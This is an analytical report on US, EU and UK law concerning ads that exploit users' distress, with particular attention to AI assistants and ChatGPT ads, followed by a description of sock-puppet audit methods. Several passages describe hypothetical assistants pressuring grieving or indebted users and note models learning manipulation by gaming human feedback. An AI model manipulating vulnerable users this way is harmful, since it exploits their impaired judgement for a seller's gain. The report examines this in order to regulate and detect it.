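The FTC's Unfairness Statement comes close to describing persuasion that targets people's emotional states. The FTC lists several ways sellers stop people from choosing freely, and one is to "exercise undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers". Its example is the promotion of fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients.

The example comes from *Travel King*, a 1975 case about trips to the Philippines for "psychic surgery", an operation that did not exist. According to the administrative judge's summary, the complaint alleged that the sellers had exploited the frustrations and hopes of seriously ill people and their families. The case is a better precedent for the widow's situation than any of the recent dark-pattern cases, because it concerned people whose circumstances made them easier to influence. The FTC gave the patients' susceptibility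 as one reason for banning the ads entirely instead of requiring fuller disclosure, so vulnerability can affect the remedy as well as whether the law was violated.

But *Travel King* was mainly a deception case, and the operations were fake. The FTC also acknowledged in a note that undue influence in advertising is hard to define, and said it would therefore use this power only against "substantial coercive-like practices and significant consumer injury". That standard excludes most ad cards, even carefully timed ones.

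An assistant that kept pressing a grieving customer to buy would come closer to coercion. The same notes cite a case against the Arthur Murray dance studios, where teams of salesmen used emotional, high-pressure tactics and refused to let customers leave the room until they had signed a contract. A sponsored agent could answer each refusal with another appeal to the customer's loneliness, much as some companion apps send guilt-inducing replies when users say goodbye. It is unclear how many such appeals would amount to coercion, since a user can always close the app.

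### Six settlements and one ruling

The FTC's dark-pattern cases involved more ordinary problems, mainly people paying for things they hadn't agreed to buy.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Age of Learning (2020) | Undisclosed renewals of a children's learning subscription, ABCmouse, and difficult cancellation | $10 million |
| Credit Karma (2022) | False claims that people were "pre-approved" for credit | $3 million |
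| Vonage (2022) | Obstacles to cancelling a phone service, and poorly disclosed termination fees | $100 million |
| Epic Games (2022) | Accidental purchases in the game Fortnite, and children's purchases without a parent's consent | $245 million |
| Publishers Clearing House (2023) | Leading people to believe that buying something would help them win a sweepstake | $18.5 million |
| Amazon (2025) | Prime sign-ups without consent, and obstructed cancellation | $2.5 billion |

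The Amazon figure consists of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation affected 35 million people. Epic's payment was for refunds, and the FTC obtained another $275 million from the company in a separate case about children's privacy.

A settlement does not prove the allegations, and only the Amazon case produced a significant court ruling, which was narrow. On 17 September 2025, a federal judge in Seattle found that Amazon had collected customers' billing information before disclosing all the important terms of Prime. He left the remaining allegations for trial as "factual matters in genuine dispute", as JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025) reports. One was whether cancellation was simple. According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes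 for Prime Memberships* (2025), a customer who clicked "End Membership" had to confirm the decision three more times. The jury trial began on 22 September, and the parties settled that week. In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025), Amazon neither admits nor denies most of the allegations.

The finding against Amazon also rested on a law other than Section 5, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which covers subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. ROSCA requires sellers to disclose the terms, get informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. It also lets the FTC seek civil penalties, which the agency normally can't get for a first violation of Section 5. Refunds under Section 5 have also been harder to get since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the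 Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to seek them in federal court.

This affects what the FTC could do about ads timed to distress. If a grief-support app signed the widow up for a monthly plan without making the renewal clear, ROSCA would apply. It wouldn't apply to a single hotel booking, so the agency would have much less leverage over the company that showed her the hotel ad.

### What the companies' own experiments revealed

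The FTC's most persuasive evidence often came from A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different customers and compares what they do. Credit Karma, which recommends financial products, tested the phrase "pre-approved" against a version that told people they had "excellent" odds. People clicked more on "pre-approved", according to FTC guidance for businesses.

For many of the "pre-approved" offers, almost a third of applicants were turned down, according to the FTC (2022). Applying also put a credit check on their records, which in many cases lowered their credit scores. The refusals showed that the "pre-approved" claim was false, and the A/B test showed that Credit Karma knew the claim affected people's behaviour. The test alone would not have shown deception, since a clear and honest phrase may also get more clicks. Credit Karma's own training materials listed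 customers' confusion at being declined for a "pre-approved" card as a common problem.

A company that tested ads on distressed and calm users might produce the second kind of evidence without the first. If the hotel ad worked better on distressed users, the result would show that the company knew their distress was profitable, but the ad could still be true. The FTC would then need to prove that the practice was unfair or that the company had broken a promise.

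Amazon's experiments are a closer model for that kind of case because they show what a company did when treating customers better reduced its revenue. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023) describes four attempts by employees, between 2018 and 2021, to make the Prime sign-up process clearer. In 2018, they changed a button from "Get FREE two-day shipping" to "Start your 30-day FREE trial" for a small group of customers. The FTC says that each time Amazon made the process clearer, subscriptions fell and managers ordered the changes undone. In 2019, a senior executive told staff to improve the process only "while not hurting signups".

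The fall in subscriptions doesn't show how many people had joined by accident, because some customers may have understood the old button and found the new one less appealing. The FTC's case was stronger because it had other evidence of accidental sign-ups. When Amazon surveyed people who cancelled, some answered that they had never meant to sign up. An internal memo described clearer wording as adjusting the total to "intentional and genuine members". Most of the figures in the complaint are redacted, so outsiders can't judge how large the problem was.

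The evidence of intent was more direct in Epic's case. An employee who designed the refund request process reported that he had deliberately put the link in an obscure place. No player found it in the latest round of testing. When he asked whether to make it easier to find, a superior replied that "it is perfect where it is at", according to the FTC.

An AI ad system might not leave evidence like this. Amazon's managers had to read the results and decide what to do, but a system that learns from clicks could come to target distressed users without anyone comparing them with other users. Investigators would then have to make that comparison themselves from the system's records.

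### Messages, complaints and unused memberships

Employees often described the problem in plain words. An Epic employee called the lack of a confirmation screen "a bit of a dark UX [user experience] pattern", and the company chose not to add one partly because it might reduce "impulse purchases". According to the FTC, a Vonage employee wrote that customers who wanted to downgrade or leave were "sent in a circle". Amazon staff called sign-up tactics "a bit of a shady world".

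Prosecutors quote the most damaging internal messages, and one employee's complaint doesn't establish a company's policy. Such messages are more convincing alongside a record of what managers did next. In the Amazon case, the FTC could match employees' warnings to particular meetings, and it alleged that the company judged its cancellation process by how many cancellations it prevented. Canceling Prime took at least six clicks across four pages with fifteen options, while joining took one or two.

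Customer complaints helped show that companies knew about the harm. Epic received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges. Vonage had received hundreds and had previously settled with 32 states over similar allegations, according to JD Supra's *The FTC's case against Vonage*. In the Age of Learning case, the FTC also relied on parents' complaints about renewals and how hard it was to cancel.

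Ads timed to distress would probably produce few complaints, so a lack of complaints would be very weak evidence that the practice wasn't happening. A parent who finds $140 of Fortnite purchases on a bank statement knows something has gone wrong. The widow would see an ordinary charge for a hotel she remembers booking, and she would have no way of knowing that her distress had triggered the ad.

The Amazon settlement used another kind of evidence, how little people had used Prime, to decide who should get money back. People who had joined through one of the disputed sign-up pages and had used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period were to receive automatic refunds of up to $51. The assumption was that people who barely use a membership probably didn't mean to buy it. Low use is a sensible rough measure for subscriptions, but it would not work for a hotel room that the widow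 booked on a bad night and then stayed in. For some other purchases, early cancellations or returns might help identify people who regretted buying.

The Publishers Clearing House case is the exception to the reliance on internal evidence, because much of it concerned emails and web pages that any customer could have saved. Some emails had subject lines that made them look like official documents, and the web pages blurred the difference between ordering a product and entering a sweepstakes. Outsiders could collect this material because the messages were similar for large numbers of people, unlike conversational ads.

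### How the evidence nearly stayed hidden

The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, but even that doesn't always work. It first demanded information from Amazon in March 2021. About 500 employees might have had relevant files, but the two sides initially searched those of just eight, whom Amazon had proposed. A year later, Amazon had produced fewer than 9,000 documents.

Business Insider then published leaked internal material about Prime. The FTC says it quickly realised that Amazon had not given it much of this material, including some it had already demanded, and that it might never have discovered the omission without the article. It also accused executives of marking ordinary business documents as legally privileged to keep them from investigators. Amazon did not admit these allegations in the settlement, but they still suggest that federal investigators may depend on an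 employee or a journalist to point them to the right files.

Settlements can make later investigations easier. The Credit Karma order requires the company to keep records of its market, behavioural and psychological research, including A/B tests and recordings of how people use its site. A similar order would require an AI company to keep the results of any experiment on how distressed users respond to ads. The Vonage order bans cancellation interfaces that have the effect of "manipulating consumers into taking certain action", as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *FTC Flexes ROSCA Muscle with $100 Million Dark Patterns Settlement with Vonage* (2022). The article describes "dark patterns" as a vague term, and companies would probably also object that a ban on manipulating the vulnerable is vague.

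### Did any of the cases turn on emotional state?

None of the six did. Emotion came up most clearly in the Amazon case, where the FTC said warning icons near the option to cancel evoked "anxiety and fear of loss". The FTC also objected to confirmshaming, wording a refusal so that people feel guilty or foolish for choosing it. Customers who didn't want Prime had to click a link saying they did not want fast, free delivery. The settlement bans that sort of wording.

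However, Amazon showed the same icons and links to everyone, whatever their mood. The FTC alleged that the design provoked an emotion, not that Amazon had detected one and acted on it. An assistant that told the widow that her husband would have wanted her to get away would be using a similar tactic, but drawing on her own life.

Some of the cases involved people who were easier to exploit. Many of Epic's players were children, and the FTC said many people affected by Publishers Clearing House's practices were older or had low incomes. An Amazon employee warned an executive in 2020 that an unexpected $12.99 charge could be a family's grocery money or the last of the rent. These facts made the harm more serious, but the practices would have been illegal without them, since a well-off adult who paid for Prime by accident had the same claim.

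Credit Karma targeted its ads. It held more than 2,500 pieces of data on each consumer, including credit and income information, and used them to choose which financial products to advertise. The FTC challenged the words "pre-approved" and the stated odds of approval, but not the use of people's financial details to decide which offers they saw.

The FTC came closer to addressing the misuse of emotional information in its 2023 case against BetterHelp, an online therapy company. BetterHelp had promised to keep its users' health information private but, according to the FTC, shared information with advertising platforms and used the fact that people had been in therapy to find similar people on Facebook. It paid $7.8 million. The case concerned the disclosure of private information and broken promises about it, so the FTC would find it much harder to use the same grounds against a company that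 kept the information in-house and made no promises about it.

### The FTC's questions to chatbot companies

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from users' engagement, how they use personal information from conversations, and how they test for harm, particularly to children and teenagers.

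The answers could be very useful because a company would have to explain, for example, whether information from an intimate conversation can reach the systems that earn it money. But the orders went out about four months before OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT, so the answers may include little about how those ads work.

The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024. The FTC can use what it learns to open investigations, but an order to provide information doesn't itself restrict what a company may do.

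### Utah's ban on using what people say

Utah has a much more specific law. HB 452, which took effect on 7 May 2025, covers mental-health chatbots and forbids their suppliers to use what a Utah user types to do any of three things:

- decide whether to show the user an ad;
- decide which product or service to advertise;
- customise how the ad appears to the user.

These rules cover most of affect-targeted persuasion. If the widow were confiding in a therapy app in Utah, the supplier could not use her message about the empty house to trigger the hotel ad or to write "You don't have to spend this weekend alone". The supplier would also have to clearly label any ad in the conversation and disclose any business relationship behind it.

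The law is also far easier to apply than Section 5. A regulator has to prove only that the supplier used the widow's words to choose or shape the ad, not that she was vulnerable, that she lost money or that the ad misled her. This also makes the rule broader, because it would equally forbid showing an ad for running shoes to a cheerful user who mentioned a marathon. That breadth seems acceptable for a service that people use as therapy, because regulators can enforce the rule. The same rule would restrict a shopping assistant much more.

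The first ban does not apply to ads for the chatbot itself, so a supplier could apparently use a user's message about loneliness to decide when to offer its own paid plan, though not how to word the offer. The law also lets a chatbot recommend that someone see a licensed professional. Utah's consumer-protection division can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

The law's main limit is its definition of a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot must hold conversations like those with a therapist, and either its supplier must present it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition, or a reasonable person must believe it can. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so it probably falls outside the law even when someone uses it for these purposes. A lawyer could argue that many reasonable people now believe it can help with their mental health, but that would be an ambitious reading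 of the definition.

### Other state and federal measures

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which restricts companies' use of health information without consent, might apply to some general assistants. It covers mental health, including facts that an algorithm infers from other data. A company could therefore violate the act if its assistant inferred from a user's messages that she was depressed and used that inference to select ads without her consent. Whether the act covers grief and loneliness is less certain, because they aren't illnesses. A company could also try to obtain consent when people sign up. Consumers can sue under the act, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on regulators.

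The newer laws on companion chatbots mostly address other dangers. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to have procedures for dealing with suicidal users and to disclose that the chatbot isn't human where someone could be misled. People injured by a violation can sue. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, has similar requirements on self-harm and disclosure. As enacted, neither law restricts the use of a person's mood to select ads. But both require companies to look for certain kinds of distress, so it matters more what else companies do with that information.

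Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies in January 2026 with questions about advertising in chatbots, but his letter creates no legal duty. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers burdensome and asked the FTC to explain how federal law might override some of them. The order can't overturn a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, but it could make other states more hesitant to copy Utah's rule or extend it to general assistants.

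## What do EU and UK law forbid?

EU law forbids companies from pressuring consumers by exploiting a serious misfortune they know about. UK law has a similar rule and defines vulnerability more broadly. These rules fit persuasion that targets people's emotions better than US law does, because they directly cover people whose circumstances impair their judgement. An investigator would still have to prove what the company knew and that it applied pressure. The EU's newer laws on AI and online services help less than one might expect.

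Suppose a man in Lyon tells an assistant that he has missed two credit-card payments, that debt collectors ring every morning, and that he panics when he hears the phone. He then sees an offer of a €3,000 loan at a high interest rate. The lender may run the assistant, or an ad system like ChatGPT's may have placed the lender's ad below the reply. Several of the rules apply differently in these two cases.

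### Pressure that exploits a misfortune

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, is the oldest and most useful of the relevant rules. It covers businesses' dealings with consumers in any medium, including ads in a chat and an assistant's own sales talk.

Courts normally judge a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and careful. Under Article 5(3), they instead consider the average member of a clearly identifiable group if the group is particularly vulnerable to the practice, the practice is likely to distort only that group's decisions, and the trader could have foreseen this effect. The article attributes vulnerability to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Severe anxiety might count as an infirmity, but a frightening month of phone calls probably doesn't.

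The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, interpreted this list broadly in 2021 guidance that doesn't bind courts. It wrote that vulnerability can also depend on context, and that companies increasingly collect data on people's moods and psychological profiles. If a practice is highly personalised, the Commission thinks courts could judge it from the viewpoint of the one person it targeted, for example by asking how a loan offer affects someone who is afraid of his phone.

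Articles 8 and 9 apply even if the consumer doesn't belong to a vulnerable group. Article 8 covers aggressive practices, including "undue influence" that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to lead to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Article 9(c) requires courts to consider whether the trader was aware of and exploited a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". Missed payments, daily calls and panic fit that description well.

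The Commission's guidance applies these articles to targeting based on personal data. In one of its examples, a trader learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events in their life, and uses this to time emotional ads. In another, a trader knows that a bank has cut someone off for failing to pay, and the person then receives credit offers meant to exploit their financial situation. The man in Lyon is in nearly the same position as the person in the second example.

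A company could still contest whether it was aware of his misfortune. A lender that runs its own assistant would have trouble denying it, since he told the assistant plainly. A lender that advertises in ChatGPT may not know, because OpenAI doesn't let advertisers see chats. OpenAI's systems have processed the message, but OpenAI isn't the lender. The Commission's guidance helps a little, since it says a platform that earns revenue from targeted ads can itself count as a trader. It is less clear whether a company is "aware" of something that only its software has processed. A firm that used software to open its letters could hardly claim not to know what they said, but the case is harder when an ad system only turned the man's message into a search query.

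The company could also deny that it applied any pressure. The directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. In *Orange Polska* (2019), a case about phone contracts that customers signed while a courier waited, the EU's Court of Justice described undue influence as forcing the consumer's will. An ad card reading "Loans from €500" probably falls short of that, however well timed, because the man can scroll past it. The case against the company would be much stronger if he hesitated and the assistant replied that the calls would stop once he signed, because that reply would be an exploitative push and the transcript would record it.

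In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions, but held that offering insurance alongside a personal loan isn't automatically aggressive. By the same reasoning, offering a loan to a worried person would not be automatically aggressive, and a court would look closely at how the assistant made the offer.

An investigator might only have to show that the man wouldn't have clicked on the card without the pressure, not that he took the loan. The directive covers any "transactional decision". The Court has interpreted this to include steps such as entering a shop, and the Commission's guidance extends it to clicking through to a seller's page.

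Some rules would apply whatever his emotional state. The directive's blacklist forbids search results that don't disclose payment for a product's inclusion or ranking, so unlabelled answer steering would be illegal wherever the answer counts as a search result. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit also requires member states to ban ads that encourage borrowing by suggesting that a loan would improve someone's finances. If the offer promised the man that he would be better off, a regulator could rely on that promise alone.

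### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025, and two of the bans concern manipulation. Fines for breaking them can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act forbids AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so the company need not have intended the distortion. An ad system that learned on its own to show expensive loans to desperate people could therefore violate it.

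Emotional state isn't on the list. In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission says that an economic situation will usually be fairly stable, but that temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness may count. It excludes "grievances or loneliness" because anyone can experience them. Article 5(1)(b) would therefore protect the man in Lyon because of his debts, but it probably wouldn't if he owed very little and panicked anyway. It wouldn't protect the widow with the hotel ad either, unless her age, a disability or her finances also made her vulnerable.

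In one of the Commission's examples, which is close to the loan case, an AI system directs ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial straits, and exploits their despair. The ban applies because of their economic situation rather than their despair.

Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone, including people whose only vulnerability is sadness or loneliness. It forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. This ban also requires significant harm. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that writes persuasive messages tailored to a person's data or weaknesses. They also cover manipulation that a system learns in training without anyone intending it, for instance by learning to game human feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced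 roughly this kind of manipulation with their simulated users.

According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices aren't manipulative in themselves if they comply with other laws. A company would rely heavily on that passage to defend an ordinary loan card. The passage would help the company less if the assistant had told the man that only a loan tonight could stop the calls.

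Much then depends on the harm. According to the Commission's guidelines, it can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines set no minimum sum. A loan that leaves the man unable to pay for food would surely qualify. One that replaces his card debts at a lower rate would not, and might help him. A regulator would need to know the terms of the loan and his finances, as well as what the assistant wrote. The widow's loss on her hotel booking would almost certainly be too small, as it would be under the US test for unfairness, so the AI Act would do little about most everyday purchases.

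The Act also regulates emotion recognition, but only in systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices. These rules do not cover software that detects panic in typed messages.

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* reports that ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, on 31 August 2026. It was the first generative AI service to come under the Act's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

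The DSA has several layers of duties. All intermediaries have a few, and online platforms have more. An online platform stores information at its users' request and spreads it to the public, as a social network or marketplace does. Section 3 of the Act's third chapter, which applies to platforms, contains two rules that would seem to suit the loan case:

- Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.
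- Article 26(3) bans ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data about health.

The strictest layer of duties applies to both very large platforms and very large search engines. As a search engine, ChatGPT must therefore follow those duties but not the platform rules in Section 3. Constantin calls this an apparently unintended side effect.

The Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web in response to prompts (Euronews, 2026). Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the platform label would have brought protection from liability. Platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload, and the label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were someone else's content.

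Article 25's ban on manipulative design would add little to this case even if ChatGPT were a platform. The article excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data-protection law already covers, as the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* shows, and a loan offer to a consumer falls under the directive.

The missing ban on ads that use sensitive data is more serious. Platforms can't show such ads even if the user consents, but data-protection law allows some uses of sensitive data with explicit consent. A search engine could therefore ask the man for that consent and then choose his ads using what it had inferred about his mental health. Even if the ban in Article 26(3) applied, it would protect him only partly, because the law classes health data as sensitive but not data about debt. The ban also covers only ads based on profiling, which means using his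 data to evaluate something about him, such as his health or finances. A system that only matched the word "debt" to a lender might not be profiling him.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT should count as both a search engine and a platform. They point to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. Their argument could still matter because the platform rules apply to any service that meets the definition, even if the Commission hasn't designated it, unless the company is small. But a private conversation about debt isn't shared with the public, so ads beside it might fall outside the platform rules even if shared GPTs were covered.

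### What the systemic-risk duties could reach

From January, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from its service. According to the Commission's announcement, these include harm to users' physical and mental well-being and to fundamental rights, which under the DSA include a high level of consumer protection. Under Article 34, companies must also consider how their systems for selecting and presenting ads contribute to these risks, and Article 35 lists changing those systems as a possible remedy. These duties could plausibly cover ads that target people in distress.

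It is less certain how much of a conversation the designation covers. Stan cites a Politico report that it may leave most of ChatGPT's conversations uncovered. If the man asks for a comparison of debt-consolidation loans and ChatGPT searches the web, his request is clearly part of the search service. If he only describes his panic and the model replies without searching, OpenAI could argue that his message isn't part of that service. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web in response to 46% of queries, so this argument could exclude more than half of them.

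Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, offer a way around this problem. Article 34 covers a service's "related systems" as well as the service itself, and they think the chat function may count as one of these. They also write that OpenAI will have to account for its ad system in the risk assessment. The ad system argument seems more promising for the loan case, because the law names ad systems, whereas the argument about chat is untested.

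These duties don't amount to a ban. OpenAI could report that ads might exploit distressed users, describe its sensitive-context exclusion as the remedy, and comply if the exclusion works reasonably well. A single badly timed loan ad wouldn't be a systemic risk, but a filter that regularly missed people in debt might be. An independent auditor will check OpenAI's compliance each year, but companies choose their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). The Commission can also investigate OpenAI and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

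Experience with other companies gives some reason for doubt. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) found that the DSA had not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' measures against harm from their ad systems work. The ad repository due in January may help, and so may the Act's provision giving outside researchers access to some of OpenAI's data.

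### When panic becomes health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies may do with the man's messages. Article 9 prohibits processing certain sensitive data, including data about physical or mental health, unless an exception applies. For advertising, the only realistic exception is explicit consent.

A message saying that his doctor prescribed tablets for panic attacks is plainly health data, but "I panic when the phone rings" could describe a disorder or an ordinary reaction to debt collectors. The Court of Justice has interpreted health data broadly. It held in 2022 that Article 9 covers sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other information, and in 2024 that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether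 or not the information is correct. So if an ad system labelled the man "anxious" and used the label to choose an ad, the company couldn't defend itself by showing that the label was often wrong.

Messages about grief, loneliness or missed payments fall outside Article 9 of the GDPR unless they reveal something about health, but the rest of the GDPR still applies to them. The company needs a lawful basis to use the messages for ads, must use them fairly, and must stop using them for direct marketing if the user objects.

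Article 9 also creates a problem for filters that protect users. To withhold ads in sensitive contexts, a filter may have to infer that someone is ill or in serious distress, and the GDPR has no obvious exception for companies that do this for the user's benefit. A company could argue that it classifies the conversation and not the person, or it could ask for explicit consent. Regulators would have little reason to act against a company whose filter only withholds ads, but much more if the company kept the filter's scores and used them elsewhere.

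### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, keeping its substance and adding rules for digital services. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on the proposal before it becomes law, and it would apply only a year after entering into force.

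Its new Article 5(3) would help the man in Lyon. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the list of vulnerabilities would include a serious misfortune or circumstance that impairs someone's judgement, wording taken from Article 9(c) of the directive. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. Courts could then judge the loan offer by its effect on people in his position, without having to rely on the Commission's guidance.

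Article 12 would extend the ban on profiling with sensitive data to traders generally, which would close much of the gap left by ChatGPT's designation. Article 10 would do the same for the ban on manipulative interfaces. Neither would ban ads simply because they target people in emotional or financial distress.

The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the Commission's concern about personalised ads that use information on individual vulnerability, such as emotional or financial distress. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 leaves out the ban. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, complains that the proposal is too soft on personalised advertising.

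The proposal is stricter about prices. Article 13 would forbid harmful personalised pricing based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is vulnerable. A lender that profiled the man and charged him more because he sounded desperate might break this rule. Showing him its standard loan for the same reason would not break it, but might still violate the general rules on aggressive practices. The Commission could have written a broader ad ban that was also limited to vulnerabilities companies already knew about. Companies would then not have had to investigate everyone's state of mind, which may have been the Commission's concern.

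### The same loan in the United Kingdom

If the man lived in Leeds instead, the EU's AI Act and DSA wouldn't protect him, and the UK has no general ban on manipulative AI. His main protection would be the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair commercial practices took effect on 6 April 2025. These rules replaced regulations based on the EU directive but kept much of their structure, including the prohibition on aggressive practices and the definition of undue influence.

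The new Act broadened the definition of vulnerability. Consumers may be vulnerable because of their age, their physical or mental health, their credulity or "the circumstances they are in", and this list isn't exhaustive. Osborne Clarke notes that the change places more responsibility on traders. Debt, daily calls from collectors and a recent bereavement are clearly circumstances, so a UK court could take account of a temporary state without having to treat it as an infirmity. It would still need evidence that the practice was unfair, for example because it was misleading or aggressive, and that it was likely to change what people in that state decided.

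The Act also lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main consumer regulator, decide for itself that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover. Previously the CMA had to go to court.

UK data-protection law still resembles the GDPR on health data. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces it, says in guidance that an inference about someone's health can count as sensitive data if an organisation makes it deliberately or treats the person differently because of it. A system that classified the man as anxious and chose a loan ad for that reason would meet both conditions.

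The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer credit, imposes further duties on lenders. Since July 2023, its Consumer Duty has required firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and the FCA expects them to pay particular attention to people whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. A lender would find it hard to justify its own assistant answering the man's message by offering an expensive loan. If the lender had advertised through ChatGPT instead, it could say that it had never seen the message, and the Consumer Duty doesn't apply to OpenAI merely because it displays the ad.

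## How does sock-puppet testing work, and what has it found in ChatGPT's ads?

In sock-puppet testing, an auditor sets up simulated users who differ in one respect and compares what a platform shows them. A test of ChatGPT published in August 2026 found that accounts representing people in poorer neighbourhoods received ads more often than those representing people in richer ones. The accounts differed in income and race but apparently not in mood, so the test does not show whether distress affects the ads people see.

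### From fake tenants to fake accounts

The method comes from tests for discrimination in housing and hiring. In housing tests, researchers sent two trained testers, one Black and one white, to ask about the same flat. The testers had matching jobs and finances, so if landlords repeatedly told only the white testers that the flat was available, race was the most likely explanation.

Christian Sandvig, Kevin Hamilton and colleagues proposed adapting this to online platforms in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). They described five types of audit:

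- **Code audit.** Researchers read the platform's source code. For an ad system that learns from clicks, they would also need the trained model and its data.
- **Noninvasive user audit.** Researchers ask ordinary users what they have seen or done on the platform.
- **Scraping audit.** Researchers send the platform many requests and record the results, without pretending to be different people.
- **Sock-puppet audit.** Software plays the part of users whose characteristics the researchers choose.
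- **Collaborative audit.** Researchers recruit real people to act as the testers.

With sock puppets, an auditor can see which ads appear when a user seems distressed and which appear when the user doesn't. A survey of users would be a poor way to find ads that depend on distress, because each user sees only one version.

### AdFisher and the rehab ads

Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta built an influential early tool for such tests, AdFisher, which they described in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015). They wanted to know how browsing affected the ads Google showed, and whether Google's Ad Settings page, where users could see the interests Google had inferred about them, gave the full picture. Their experiments worked like this:

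1. AdFisher opened a batch of browsers with fresh profiles, so that none had a history.
2. It randomly assigned half of them to a treatment group and half to a control group.
3. The treated browsers visited a set of websites, for example the most popular sites about substance abuse. The control browsers did nothing.
4. All the browsers then went to a news site that carried Google's ads, reloaded it several times and recorded the ads.
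5. Using part of the data, AdFisher learned which ads best distinguished the two groups.
6. It checked on the rest of the data whether the groups really differed, using a permutation test.

Step 5 is needed because browsers see many ads, and some will appear more often in one group by chance. Choosing the comparison on one part of the data and testing it on another keeps the auditor from mistaking a chance difference for a finding.

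A permutation test calculates how often random assignment alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In an invented example, five treated browsers see 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 rehab ads, and five control browsers see 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. There are 252 ways to divide ten browsers into two groups of five. Only the actual division gives the treated group a total of 30 ads or more, so if the treatment had no effect, the chance of this result would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4%.

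Many standard statistical tests assume that each browser's results are independent of the others', which is often false for ads. One browser may receive the last ad an advertiser can afford that day, so the next browser gets something else. A permutation test avoids this assumption and relies instead on the auditor's random assignment of browsers.

In the substance-abuse experiment, the treated browsers received many ads for the Watershed, a rehabilitation centre, on news pages, while the control browsers received none. Yet the visits did not change the Ad Settings page, so a person shown these ads would have found no explanation on the page meant to provide one.

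Datta and colleagues suggested that the cause was remarketing, in which a company advertises to people who have already visited its site. The browsers had visited the Watershed's site, so Google may never have classified anyone as having an addiction. The ads might also have helped some people. But the experiment shows that a sensitive circumstance can affect someone's ads without appearing in what the platform says it knows about them, so auditors can't rely on such statements in place of testing.

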